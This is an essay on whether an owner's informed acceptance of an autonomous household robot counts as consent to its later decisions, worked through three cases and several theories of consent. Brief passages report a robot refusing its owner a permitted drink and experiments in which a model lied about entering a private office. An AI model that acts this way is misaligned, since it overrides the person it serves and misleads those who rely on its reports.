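# Informed acceptance of autonomous robots as consent to their decisions

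## What it would mean to accept a robot's decisions

Informed acceptance of an autonomous robot means knowingly taking into one's home or life a machine that chooses many of its own actions. To consent is to permit someone to do what would otherwise wrong you. Does an owner who accepts the robot also consent to what it later decides? Philosophers and lawyers developed their ideas about consent mostly from surgery, medical research, sex and contracts, where one party asks another for permission to do something fairly definite. A household robot fits that pattern badly because the owner agrees once, at the start, when nobody could list the decisions it will later make.

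Companies have begun to sell such machines. The robotics company 1X opened pre-orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000 or $499 a month (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, *NEO Home Robot*, 2025). According to Heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, 1X planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026. Tau Robotics now sends humanoid robots to clean the homes of selected applicants in San Francisco for $30 an hour, though a person at a central location operates each robot with help from AI (Maxam, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, 2026).

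The robots at issue are autonomous embodied agents. There is no single definition of a robot, but Kaminski (2019), in *Robots in the Home*, an essay on American privacy law, finds some consensus that robots sense, think, and then act on the physical world. Cameras and other sensors register what is in the room. Software uses those signals to estimate what the things are and picks a movement, motors carry it out, and the sensors register the result. The robot is autonomous to the extent that it repeats this cycle without a command for each step. NEO's owners, for example, are supposed to give it a list of chores and a time, and come back to a cleaner house. If a chore is to tidy the study, the robot has to work out the rest, including which drawer, which pile, and what counts as rubbish. Here, to "decide" means only to select one action when others were open. The word implies nothing about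 whether the robot has a mind or knows what a letter is.

A robot's body matters because some of its physical actions are irreversible, whereas a file deleted by a software agent may survive in a backup. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, treats this irreversibility as the main difference between consent problems with robots and those with software agents.

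### One owner, three decisions

Suppose an owner reads her new robot's manual from cover to cover. In it the maker warns that the robot learns and may act unexpectedly. She understands the warning about as well as anyone would, and takes the robot home. Over the following months:

- While tidying, the robot throws away a bundle of old family letters as waste.
- One evening she asks for another drink, and the robot refuses to bring it.
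- She falls, and the robot cracks one of her ribs while lifting her.

She complains about all three. The maker answers that she knew what she was buying and accepted it.

The manual is invented, but its warning resembles what real makers tell their customers. Jang and colleagues advertise that NEO will learn new skills with use and grow in abilities "with every software update". 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) add that the product specifications are only a general illustration and not a warranty, and limit the company's liability under those terms to the deposit, as far as the law allows. The same terms have the buyer "consent" to a privacy policy, but contain no clause about what the robot may decide to do in the house. The terms of sale come later, at purchase. Some makers keep their robots out of the home. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) describes its robot as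 not intended for use in the home, or near people who may not appreciate its hazards, except as the documentation provides.

The three complaints differ in kind. The letters are property, and the robot made a factual error by taking them for rubbish. With the rib, the robot was doing what she presumably wanted but did it badly, or perhaps as well as anyone could with a frail person on a hard floor. The drink involves no damage, and the robot may even have been right about her health, but she objects that the choice was hers. In *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015), the robotics news site Robohub polled people on a related case about a care robot and a 68-year-old alcoholic named Emma, and summed up the result as depending on who owns the robot. In the running example the drinker owns the robot, so no doctor or relative can claim the final say on the grounds that they bought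 it.

### The structure of consent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* says that, in the basic form of consent, A consents to B's doing something to A under a certain description. One of its examples is a man who consents to a physician's touching his testicles as part of a cancer examination. His consent does not cover touching for another purpose, even if the physician's hand moves in exactly the same way.

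In this form, the case of the letters has the owner as A and, for the moment, whoever answers for the robot as B. The owner agreed to what happened in the study under the description "clearing out waste", but not under the description "destroying my family's letters". The maker's answer relies on a much wider description, "whatever the robot decides", and it is far from obvious that anyone can consent under a description like that. Theories of the scope of consent, the set of actions that a given act of consent permits, disagree about what would settle the question.

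Healey (2018) argues in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* that when X validly consents to Y's doing something, X cancels a duty that Y owed to X not to do it. Because Y owed that duty to X, the consent removes only X's complaint. In Healey's example, X lets Y eat her salad, but Y has promised Z not to eat it, so Y still wrongs Z by eating it. Similarly, if the letters belonged partly to the owner's brother, her permission would not remove his complaint.

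Another of Healey's cases is relevant to the rib. A patient consents to either of two operations, and the surgeon performs one while believing that the other is much better for the patient. The surgeon had permission but still wronged the patient, because the consent removed the duty not to cut but not the duty of care. So even if the owner did permit the robot to lift her by any hold it chose, she might still have a complaint about how it lifted her. To rule that out, the maker would have to show that she also waived the duty of care, which is a far bigger concession than agreeing to be picked up.

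"Consent" can mean a state of mind, but medical practice requires some outward expression of it, which may be as slight as not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that such silence is real consent only where a convention makes it so. Ordering a robot is an outward act, but no convention yet exists by which it expresses agreement to the robot's sorting one's papers. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019) finds the same gap with much simpler machines, asking whether a robot vacuum cleaner may presume the consent of people who have never given it and happen to be in the room. The claim that the owner *would* have agreed if asked concerns only hypothetical consent, and for the letters it is plainly false.

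### When consent is valid, and why anyone requires it

Consent is usually considered valid, meaning that it succeeds in giving permission, if the person has the capacity to decide, decides voluntarily, and is sufficiently informed. Coercion makes the decision involuntary. Kiener (2021) describes the common view that consent creates a permission only if nobody coerced the person into it. By stipulation, the owner in the example was capable and free on the day she took the robot home. Real cases will be less clear, such as that of an old man who has little choice because his children offer him the robot or a nursing home.

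The third condition is the main difficulty. Bromwich and Millum point out in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that the person must understand what she is authorising, but cannot be required to understand everything about it. Nobody knows everything about an experimental vaccine, which is why researchers run the trial. Bioethicists generally accept that a volunteer can validly consent to a drug whose side effects are still undiscovered, so ignorance of what will happen does not by itself invalidate consent. The maker's best argument is that an owner who has been honestly warned that the robot may act unexpectedly is in the same position as the volunteer. This comparison is weak because the volunteer knows what the researchers will do (inject this substance, on these dates) and lacks only knowledge of its effects, while the owner does not know what the robot will do.

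Other writers doubt that traditional consent can extend this far. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), which deals with personal data and generative AI, identifies specificity, foreseeability and reversibility as three assumptions behind such consent. The loss of the letters meets none of them, since the owner did not specifically agree to it, did not foresee it, and cannot reverse it. But reversibility cannot be a strict requirement, because people validly consent to amputations. How much an owner must understand remains in dispute, and *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which deals with social robots, raises the practical questions of how anyone could tell that a user had understood enough and who is responsible for ensuring that she does.

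The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven reasons from medical ethics for requiring consent even when someone else might choose better. These reasons do not all favour the owner on the same points.

Protection is the simplest reason to require consent, since people usually know their own good better than others do and care about it more. But if that were the only reason, it would not apply when an expert or a reliable algorithm knew better, and the robot could be right to withhold the drink. Autonomy, or governing one's own life, supports her claim to the drink whether or not it is good for her. It explains less well what is wrong with violations that don't interfere with a choice someone is making, such as a surgeon experimenting on a patient who is already under anaesthetic for something else. Self-ownership easily explains that case, since the patient owns her body, but it does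 not explain why anyone should have to inform her before asking for consent.

Personal integrity is the idea that a person has a special relation to her body, and a gradually weaker one to things further from it. This reason applies to both the rib and the letters. The philosopher Judith Thomson observed that touching an unwilling person is a worse transgression than touching her shoes, but that touching her shoes is still a small one even when she is not wearing them. Old family letters seem much closer to a person than shoes. The remaining reasons have more to do with the other party. Consent requirements help to prevent deceit and assault, sustain trust, and keep people from falling under another's arbitrary control. This last reason may also explain why volunteers in medical research can withdraw at any point, whatever they signed.

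### Four things "acceptance" can mean

The maker's answer, "you accepted it", can mean at least four things, and it sounds stronger than it is because it slides between them.

In its weakest sense, acceptance is willingness to use a product. Researchers measure this willingness in surveys, but it doesn't show whether people have permitted what the product does. *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* asked patients about operations in which a robot would do part of the work by itself. A few saw no ethical issue and thought of the robot as another tool. Still, participants consistently stressed informed consent, and one wanted patients to know "who and what is performing it". They treated willingness to have the robot as separate from permission for what it does. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* likewise treats informed consent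 as indispensable for humanoid care robots, even though their services are closer to company and help than to medical treatment.

Acceptance can also mean giving permission for an act, which is how Healey analyses consent. An act that would otherwise wrong someone does not wrong her if she has permitted it. If the owner had told the robot to throw out everything in the blue box, forgetting that the letters were in it, she could regret the loss, but it would be hard to say that anyone had wronged her.

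Taking on a risk is also different from giving permission, though people often confuse the two. A woman who crosses a busy road knows that a driver may hit her. She accepts that risk in some sense, but she has not permitted any driver to hit her. Under the legal doctrine of assumption of risk, a person who knowingly runs a risk sometimes loses the right to complain. Kaminski cites a couple who were photographed embracing at a fair and could not complain of a privacy violation when the photograph appeared in print, because by embracing in public they had assumed the risk that it would circulate. She also notes that robots may make decisions outside what their owners believe they have agreed to, which could affect how far any implied consent or assumed risk extends. A warning that the robot "may act unexpectedly" reads most naturally as a warning of risk. It is evidence that the owner knew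 something might go wrong with the lifting, but very weak evidence that she permitted anyone to injure her.

Finally, accepting a robot's decisions can mean giving it the authority to make them. Healey distinguishes this from permissive consent. Someone who consents to an authority gives it the power to impose new duties on her, as a citizen does when she consents to a state. In the drink example, the robot has little need for permission to refuse, because declining to fetch someone a drink does not ordinarily wrong her. But for the refusal to stand despite her protest, she would have to have given the robot authority over her drinking, and buying a machine to do chores is an unlikely way to do that.

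Delegation does not show that accepting a robot means consenting to its decisions, either. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that a user who sends an AI agent to act online transfers her authority to it within a scope, and that the agent does wrong if it exceeds that scope. But that agent uses her powers toward other people, for her purposes, whereas a robot that refuses her a drink exercises power over her. If she had told the robot in the morning to refuse her a third glass at night, the refusal would carry out her own decision, but in the example she gave no such instruction.

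### Who receives the consent

Consent goes to someone. In the formula that someone is B, and with a household robot there are three candidates.

The robot is the natural recipient of the owner's consent, since it did the lifting. On Healey's account, however, consent releases the recipient from a duty, so the robot can receive it only if robots can owe duties. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) argues similarly from contract law that bots, which are not conscious and cannot consent, therefore cannot be anyone's agents and are merely tools of the people who deploy them. This has an odd result in the home: if the owner counts as the deployer, then she destroyed her own letters, much as if she had fed them into a shredder by mistake, and the question of consent never comes up. But the argument assumes that bots do only what their deployers program them to do. The owner programmed nothing, and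 the maker of a robot like NEO keeps changing its software after the sale.

There is another reason to doubt that a robot can be the recipient of consent. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, imagines a wife who can raise a physical barrier whenever her husband approaches her against her will. She has complete control over what happens, but something is badly wrong if she has to rely on that control, because he does not recognise that her consent matters. Healey makes this claim about close relationships between people, and people do not object to a dishwasher's inability to recognise anything. Still, the example shows that an owner may have an off switch without having a power of consent.

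A remote operator, when there is one, is a much better candidate for receiving consent, because a person can owe duties and be released from them. 1X lets owners schedule one of its staff, a "1X Expert", to guide NEO through chores it does not know, and at Tau Robotics a person is always at the controls. But an operator can also read the owner's letters. Kaminski asks whether people who let a robot in are also agreeing to let in the third parties with which it communicates. An owner who agreed to have a machine tidy her study has not obviously agreed to have a stranger look through it, and she may not even know afterwards whether the robot was acting on its own or under the operator's control. Haklidir raises a related worry about robots working together, where the original consent has to pass through several machines before it becomes a physical action.

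The maker is the most plausible remaining recipient of the owner's consent, because a company can owe duties and this one wrote the warning and shaped the robot's behaviour. But the maker did not itself lift her or refuse her a drink; it built, sold and updated a machine that would do such things. Medicine may soon face a similar split. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* describes a hypothetical operation that a robot performs by itself while the surgeon supervises in case it malfunctions, with no meaningful input into what it does. That patient at least knows which operation she is having. The owner most clearly permitted the maker to put into her home a machine whose particular actions neither of them could list, and she may well have validly consented to that. The maker needs a further argument to show that her consent also covers the letters, the drink and the rib, and how much that argument must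 establish depends on how much of the robot's behaviour anyone could have foreseen.

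## Why a household robot's decisions cannot be foreseen

A maker who warns that a robot "may act unexpectedly" could mean several things. The robot might fail by chance, at a measured rate. It might meet a situation that nobody tested. Its software might change after the sale. It might do something that nobody can explain even afterwards. Or a person might be controlling its arms remotely. An owner can know a good deal in advance about some of these possibilities and almost nothing about others, so she learns little from the warning unless she knows which one the maker means.

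### From a camera image to a movement

A traditional factory robot repeats movements that an engineer programmed. A robot that has to tidy an unfamiliar study needs more flexible control, so makers now generally use a learned control model, a very large mathematical function that engineers fit to examples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes two such models, one that plans and one that converts camera images and the person's request into motor commands.

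Google DeepMind (2026) gives the example of asking Apollo 2, a humanoid built by the company Apptronik, to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf. In simplified form, this happens:

1. The cameras photograph the room, and software turns the pictures and the words of the request into long lists of numbers.
2. The planning model breaks the request into stages, such as walking to the table and picking up the can.
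3. For the current stage, the control model combines the numbers using a huge set of stored values called weights. The result is another list of numbers, which says where each joint should be over the next moment.
4. The motors move the joints, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

The weights come from training. The designer of a set of robot challenges describes the usual method in an interview in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. A person remotely operates the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. A training program compares the model's movements with the person's and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. More video demonstrations were enough for inserting a key or spreading peanut butter, tasks the designer had expected to require a sense of force.

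If the robot throws away a bundle of letters, the most likely reason is that the bundle produced numbers similar to those of things that people threw away in the demonstrations. Engineers can find out what the model does with a bundle of letters by showing it one, but they can't look up the answer in the weights, which contain no written rule such as "throw away old paper".

### Chance at a known rate

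Suppose a maker has tested its robot and found one serious error in every 10,000 tasks. Nobody can predict which task will go wrong, but the maker knows the odds and can disclose them, as surgeons do before an operation. The cracked rib may have been this kind of event, if the maker knew that its robot injures a certain small share of the frail people it lifts.

Small error rates add up when a robot works every day. For example, a robot that does 20 tasks a day does 20 × 365 = 7,300 tasks in a year. If each task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error, and an error in one task doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the chance of a year without a serious error is 0.9999^7,300, or about 48%. The chance of at least one serious error is therefore about 52% in a year and about 97% over five years. To get the yearly chance down to 1%, the maker would need a robot that made one serious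 error in roughly 726,000 tasks.

An owner could hear "one in 10,000", remember it correctly, and still believe that it will probably never happen to her.

The assumption that errors are independent is convenient but probably false. A robot that mistakes old letters for rubbish is likely to do it again the next time it finds some. If errors cluster in this way while the average stays the same, fewer homes have a serious error in a given year, but those homes have several. An owner with a study full of old paper can't infer her own risk from the average.

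### Situations with no known rate

A robot would have to complete about 30,000 tasks without a serious error before a statistician could say, with 95% confidence, that its true rate of serious errors was below one in 10,000. One household would need just over four years to reach that number. A maker with 1,500 robots in use could reach it in a day if it could detect every serious error. Even then, the result would apply only to homes and tasks like those counted. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they can't. The chance that a bundle of family letters will turn up in a pile of waste paper seems closer to uncertainty.

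Published tests are far too small to measure rare errors, but they show how much performance depends on the task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports on general-purpose language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, controlling a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and the second-best in 43.

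Those 61 successes were spread very unevenly across tasks. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, which accounts for 30 of them. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing a package. But across 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The 61% figure would badly mislead someone who mainly wants help with the washing.

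Success rates can be much higher where little varies. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest control model. In a trial of the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apollo 2 robots picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts were made or how long the trial ran, so it is hard to say how precise the 96% is. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports lower rates for the same model on some other jobs, with 93% for closing a toolbox and, on two tasks closer to household work, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

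A success rate also doesn't show what kind of failure to expect. In the dishwasher task, the robot succeeds if the dish rests in the rack and the robot has let go, so a dish left on the table and a dish broken on the floor both count as failures. Even a success can involve some damage. Artificial Analysis counts the plants as watered if each pot gets enough and the robot spills no more than 20% of the water. The test is simulated, but in a real home a spill that size could damage a wooden floor.

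One robot might fail at four tasks in a hundred, always by stopping and asking for help, while another fails at one in a hundred by dropping whatever it is holding. The second has the better success rate, but a frail person who needs lifting should choose the first. To choose sensibly, she would need to know how often each kind of failure happens, how bad it is, and whether anyone can undo it.

Some failures are hard to anticipate because the same model behaves well when people ask it what it would do. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both in text and as controllers of a simulated robot. In text, the models were nearly always safe and honest. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a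 knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so 30% is not a rate to expect in a real nursery. But a buyer couldn't rule out such a failure by questioning the robot in the shop, because it would probably give the right answer.

### Change after the sale

Even if an owner knew every rate on the day of purchase, those rates would apply only to that day's software. On its product page for *NEO*, 1X promises early owners only "basic autonomy" at first. In a later press release, 1X said that NEO was starting to learn on its own and could now "generate and execute actions across countless scenarios".

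A robot can change in two ways. It may store facts about its own household, such as where the cups go, and act on them. Or the maker may retrain the control model, perhaps with recordings from many homes, and send new weights to every robot. Retraining is harder to predict, because a model's skills share the same weights, and an adjustment that improves its folding may also alter how it grips a person's arm. Evidence about the old weights then loses much of its value. If the maker had counted 30,000 faultless tasks before the update, it would have reason to start counting again. (Whether it would also have to ask the owner again is a separate matter.)

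An update from the maker could explain the refused drink. The robot brings drinks all spring, the update makes it more cautious about alcohol, and the owner finds out one evening when she asks for another drink.

Updates may bring large changes, since the underlying models are improving very quickly. Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control models, tracks five sets of robot tasks. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best system now succeeds at least 80% of the time on 43% of those tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Nine of the ten highest-ranked systems came out in those three months. Most of this is good news for owners, although a robot with an 80% success rate would still fail at four out of 20 tasks a day. The connection between model and machine can matter as much as the model. In earlier tests, researchers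 at Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. An update that changes only this connection could therefore change what the robot can do without changing how it looks to its owner.

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), the law professor Ryan Calo uses the term "emergence" for useful behaviour that a robot's designers did not anticipate. His example is a hybrid car whose designers give it the goal of saving fuel and some freedom to experiment. About a month after delivery, one car learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery. It runs its petrol engine in the garage overnight to charge, and the fumes kill everyone in the house. The designers would have expected a driverless car to hit somebody eventually, but not to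 poison a family while parked. Calo is interested in the problem this creates for liability, which often depends on what someone could have foreseen.

Emergence partly supports the maker's side. The car was finding savings its designers hadn't thought of, as they had built it to do, and they could not have promised an end to surprises without giving up that feature. Likewise, someone who buys a robot because it can work things out for itself has asked for some surprises, but not necessarily for every kind. She wanted the robot to find its own way of clearing the study, but it surprised her by what it counted as clutter.

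Calo's example also shows that whether anyone could have foreseen an event depends on how one describes it. It is easy to foresee that the car will run its engine at an odd time, but not that it will poison the family, until someone has told the story. After that, any engineer can add a rule against running the engine in a closed garage, so a harm that nobody could foresee in the first robot of its kind may be common knowledge by the third.

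### Decisions that nobody can explain afterwards

If a household robot throws away a bundle of its owner's old letters, she will want to know why. The maker may be unable to tell her, even with a complete record of the camera images, her instruction and the angle of every joint. The record shows that the model's weights turned the image into a movement towards the bin, but not whether this happened because the bundle was on the floor, because it was tied with string or because the paper was yellowed.

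Engineers can learn what would have changed an outcome by experimenting with one change at a time. In RoboColiseum, a simulated contest covered by 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. When instructed to grip the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. In another trial, the experimenters removed the model's record of its own earlier actions, and it put a block into a box in two of four layouts, down from all four. In the failures, it picked up the block and then repeated the same useless movement. Such experiments take time and a laboratory, and their results may not apply to the next case.

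If the robot can talk, the owner can ask it why it moved as it did, but its answer is another model output and may not describe what led to the movement. The answer may even be false about what the robot did. In experiments by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

When nobody can explain a robot's mistake, its later decisions are harder to foresee, because people use explanations of one mistake to predict the next. If a human cleaner says she threw out letters because they were on the floor, the owner knows to keep papers off the floor. Cleaners can be wrong about their own reasons too, but they know what a family letter is. If nobody can tell the owner why a robot threw the letters out, she doesn't know whether it will throw out her photographs.

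### A person at the controls

Home robots on sale in late 2026 still depend partly on people. When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, every task required a remote operator who watched through the robot's cameras, according to DroneXL (2025). Merritt (2026) reported in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO still needed help. In October 2026, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра described it in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) as already on sale but working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset. 1X instead writes that its Experts can "remotely supervise" the robot. Before the planned first deliveries, OODA Loop noted that the company had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch.

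Demonstrations don't settle whether a household robot's decisions can be foreseen. In *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, 钟 (2026) cites Wired's report that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a video of NEO's new hands. 钟 also considers 1X well behind its rival Figure, whose Helix 02 model had controlled a robot washing dishes without such help. Cheaper robots are also on the way, and Notebookcheck mentions a household robot from SwitchBot that is supposedly the most affordable of its kind.

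An operator makes some of the robot's behaviour easier to foresee. A person would probably recognise a bundle of family letters and leave it alone. But operators differ, and the owner may not know who is controlling the robot on a given day. If NEO handles her papers carefully for a month while a person controls it, she may expect the same care when it acts by itself, though she has learned very little about what it will do then. The sessions can also shape the robot's later behaviour, since 1X plans to use data from remote operation to improve the software, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a Humanoid Home Robot*.

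Owners could know more in advance about remote operation than about the other four sources of unpredictability, because the maker knows exactly when a person takes over. Particle.news lists controls that let owners authorise sessions, blur the people in view and mark areas as off limits. An opinion article in The Robot Report recommends that 1X embrace remote work as the product's main purpose and says the company would have to be open about when a person is in control.

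### What an owner can know in advance

The maker could tell an owner in one page of the manual that all five sources exist. How much more she could learn depends on the source. If the maker has collected enough data on chance errors and publishes it, she could learn their rate and the injuries and breakages they usually cause. She would then be in much the same position as a patient who hears the odds before an operation. She can know that updates will come, and perhaps when, but even the maker may not know everything an update will change. She can also know that some decisions will stay unexplained, which helps her decide whether to have the robot but not predict what it will do on a given day.

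Unfamiliar situations are the hardest to foresee because nobody can list them. In this case, the owner and the maker each know something the other doesn't. The maker knows roughly how its robot sorts paper but has never seen the owner's study. The owner knows that the letters are there and that they look like rubbish, but not how the robot sorts paper. They might have foreseen the loss if they had combined what they knew, but the most either could have foreseen alone was that the robot would some day throw away something that somebody wanted.

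## What a person permits by letting a robot in

A person can expect a mistake without permitting it, so even if a maker could show that its customers foresee mistakes, it would still have to show that their consent covers those mistakes.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, treats consent as an attitude like belief, which always concerns a thing under some description. A party guest can believe that the man by the door is a waiter without believing that her host's brother is a waiter, even if they are the same man. Likewise, a person can consent to an act under one description but not another. O'Neill concludes that consent does not automatically extend to what the agreed description logically implies, to the act's effects, or to its more specific aspects. For example, a patient who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive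 result would mean has not consented to receiving the bad news.

Consent to an act also may not cover the way someone carries it out. Tilton and Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, imagine a householder who says "yes, you may come in" to people who then come back in the middle of the night and enter without knocking. She consented to their entering her home, but not to this entry. So even if a maker truthfully says that the owner agreed to tidying and that the robot tidied, she might not have consented to how it tidied.

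O'Neill thinks people consent to rather little in the required way, and that consent can therefore justify rather little. If so, the owner's consent might not cover even the parts of the tidying she was happy with, because she had no detailed description of those in mind either.

### One act under many descriptions

When the robot put the bundle in the bin, it was tidying the study and also destroying the owner's letters. It was also moving 200 grams of paper with a gripper from a factory she knew nothing about. Her consent can't have covered only the descriptions she had thought of, because every act has descriptions that nobody has thought of, and so she would have permitted nothing at all. It also can't have covered every act that could count as tidying, because then she would have permitted the destruction of her letters by asking for a tidy study.

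In *The Scope of Consent*, the philosopher Neil Manson describes a patient who lets a clinician take blood, not knowing that the syringe comes from Scotland. The clinician doesn't wrong her by using it. Manson thinks the fact that she would have agreed anyway doesn't fully explain why, because people's consent often stands even when they would have refused had they known everything. In his example, a woman has casual sex with a man who then pesters her for weeks. She did consent, even though she now wishes she hadn't.

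Manson's own explanation is that a norm forbids puncturing people's skin without permission, but no norm forbids touching them with Scottish things. So the patient must know about the puncture and intend to allow it, but she needn't know where the syringe came from. In general, the descriptions of an act that matter are those under which it would breach her rights without her consent.

In *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill treat consent as a waiver. A person who consents sets aside particular obligations, prohibitions or rights in a limited way, and she can never make the waiver completely explicit. In a line that Simons quotes, the legal theorist Heidi Hurd writes that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". The host waives the rule against entering her house for these guests and for one evening, but they still may not take her jewellery.

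On this view, the maker has to name the right that the robot would otherwise have breached and show that the owner made an exception to it. She plainly made an exception to her right that others leave her papers alone. She also made one to her right that others not throw out her things, but only for some things. Manson notes that someone who lends her car does not also lend her catapult, and for the same reason, permission to throw out old newspapers does not cover letters.

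The maker could reply that the exception covered whatever the robot *classified* as rubbish, because somebody has to sort the pile and the owner left that to the robot. The idea of a waiver is consistent with this reply and helps us see that the two sides disagree about whose judgement of "rubbish" her permission depended on, but we need a further theory to decide who is right.

A maker might try to avoid the dispute by having the buyer sign a form that reads "I consent to whatever the robot decides". Manson distinguishes the content of an act of consent, which is what the person says or means to permit, from its normative scope, which is what the consent makes permissible. In one of his cases, a woman tells somebody that he may use an item she owns jointly with a partner, not knowing that the partner has already sold it. Her consent has clear content but permits nothing. A form signed under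 threat of death also permits nothing, whatever its wording. The robot buyer's form would have very broad content, but its scope would remain open. At the least, it could not permit the robot to throw out a library book, because the book does not belong to the buyer.

### Intention, communication or evidence

Suppose a woman lets a friend stay in her summer house while she is away. May the friend bring her partner, or her dog? Woodard uses a case like this in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* to introduce the three accounts of scope that Dougherty (2021) compares.

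On the mental account, the friend may bring the dog if the host intends to release her from the duty not to bring it, even if the host never mentions dogs. Its defenders appeal to autonomy. They argue that consent lets a person control her moral boundaries, and that she controls them most easily if her decision alone is enough to give consent.

The successful communication account also requires the friend to correctly understand that the host intends to permit the dog. The argument is that a person doesn't really control what others do unless they act *because* that person consented.

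Dougherty rejects both accounts because both make the host's intention necessary. Woodard illustrates the objection with a host who tells a friend, "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever. The dog is a Labrador, and the host privately intends not to allow Labradors. It still seems that the friend may bring the dog, because the host's public words count for more than her private intention.

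Dougherty prefers an evidential account. Consent still requires the host to express her will in some way, but the evidence determines what her consent covers. An act falls within its scope if the evidence available to the friend, and the evidence the friend would have after making the inquiries she ought to make, both sufficiently support the interpretation that the host intended to permit it. The evidence might include customs about house guests, earlier conversations, and what the friend knows about the host's tastes. How strong it must be depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be. The account rests on the idea that consent matters because the person who receives it can use it to justify her conduct to the person who gave it.

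Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, objects that Dougherty has turned a duty to check into a condition of consent itself. In one example, someone asks to have friends over in Ichikawa's back yard. He says yes, but a passing train drowns out his answer, and he hurries off. Ichikawa thinks he has consented, and that the other person has a duty to check because they can't be sure he has. Going ahead without checking would be careless about his property rights, but it wouldn't violate them. On Dougherty's principle, the gathering falls outside his consent because the evidence is too weak. The principle also has an odd consequence when a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English. The doctor could bring the biopsy within the scope of the consent by learning more about how the patient speaks, even if the patient did nothing further. Dougherty's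 earlier essay, *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence*, described diligence as a duty to investigate whether a partner is willing, which is closer to Ichikawa's view.

Woodard admires the book but similarly worries that the principle may merge what someone consented to with whether it was permissible to act on her apparent consent. On Dougherty's account, nobody consents by accident, so people control whether they consent. Woodard finds it strange that they don't also control what they consent to. Her most practical complaint is that the principle is very hard to use. Anyone applying it must weigh conventions, personal history, the stakes and the burden of finding out more, and two people in a dispute will probably weigh them differently. It would be even harder for engineers designing a household robot, who would need to do much of the weighing before the robot reached its owner.

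*Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* (Bolinger, 2019) gives a good reason not to make consent depend entirely on private intention. Bolinger imagines Arnold, who asks Beth to perform an elective operation. If his consent depended on an inner state she could never observe, Beth would risk seriously wronging him however clearly he said yes. She might reasonably refuse to operate, and Arnold would not get the surgery he wanted. Bolinger concludes that communicating consent can be enough even without the intention behind it, provided that it is public knowledge in the community that the behaviour signals consent, and that people who don't want to consent can avoid the behaviour without undue burden. She requires a clearer signal where mistakes would be serious.

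Buying a robot surely meets these conditions as a signal that the robot may clean the floor. But it fails the publicity condition as a signal that the robot may do whatever it decides, because few buyers know of any such convention or expect others to know of it. It might also fail the cost condition. Most people can easily do without a household robot today, but a frail woman whose only alternative is a nursing home would lose a great deal by refusing one.

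Conventions about household robots may change, however, perhaps with the makers' help. Tilton and Ichikawa argue that when people leave details unstated, convention settles by default what they consent to. A woman who agrees to a kiss after a first date doesn't have to specify where, but people with unusual preferences have to state them. At present, an owner would probably expect a robot to follow the customs of human cleaners, who empty the waste-paper basket and leave private papers alone. If makers repeated their warnings often enough, people might come to expect owners to lock away anything they wanted to keep. Tilton and Ichikawa accept that even a bad convention can determine what people agree to. Bolinger holds that a signal cannot convey consent if avoiding it is too burdensome. On her view, makers could not create permission simply by getting everyone used to such a burden.

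### The letters, the drink and the rib

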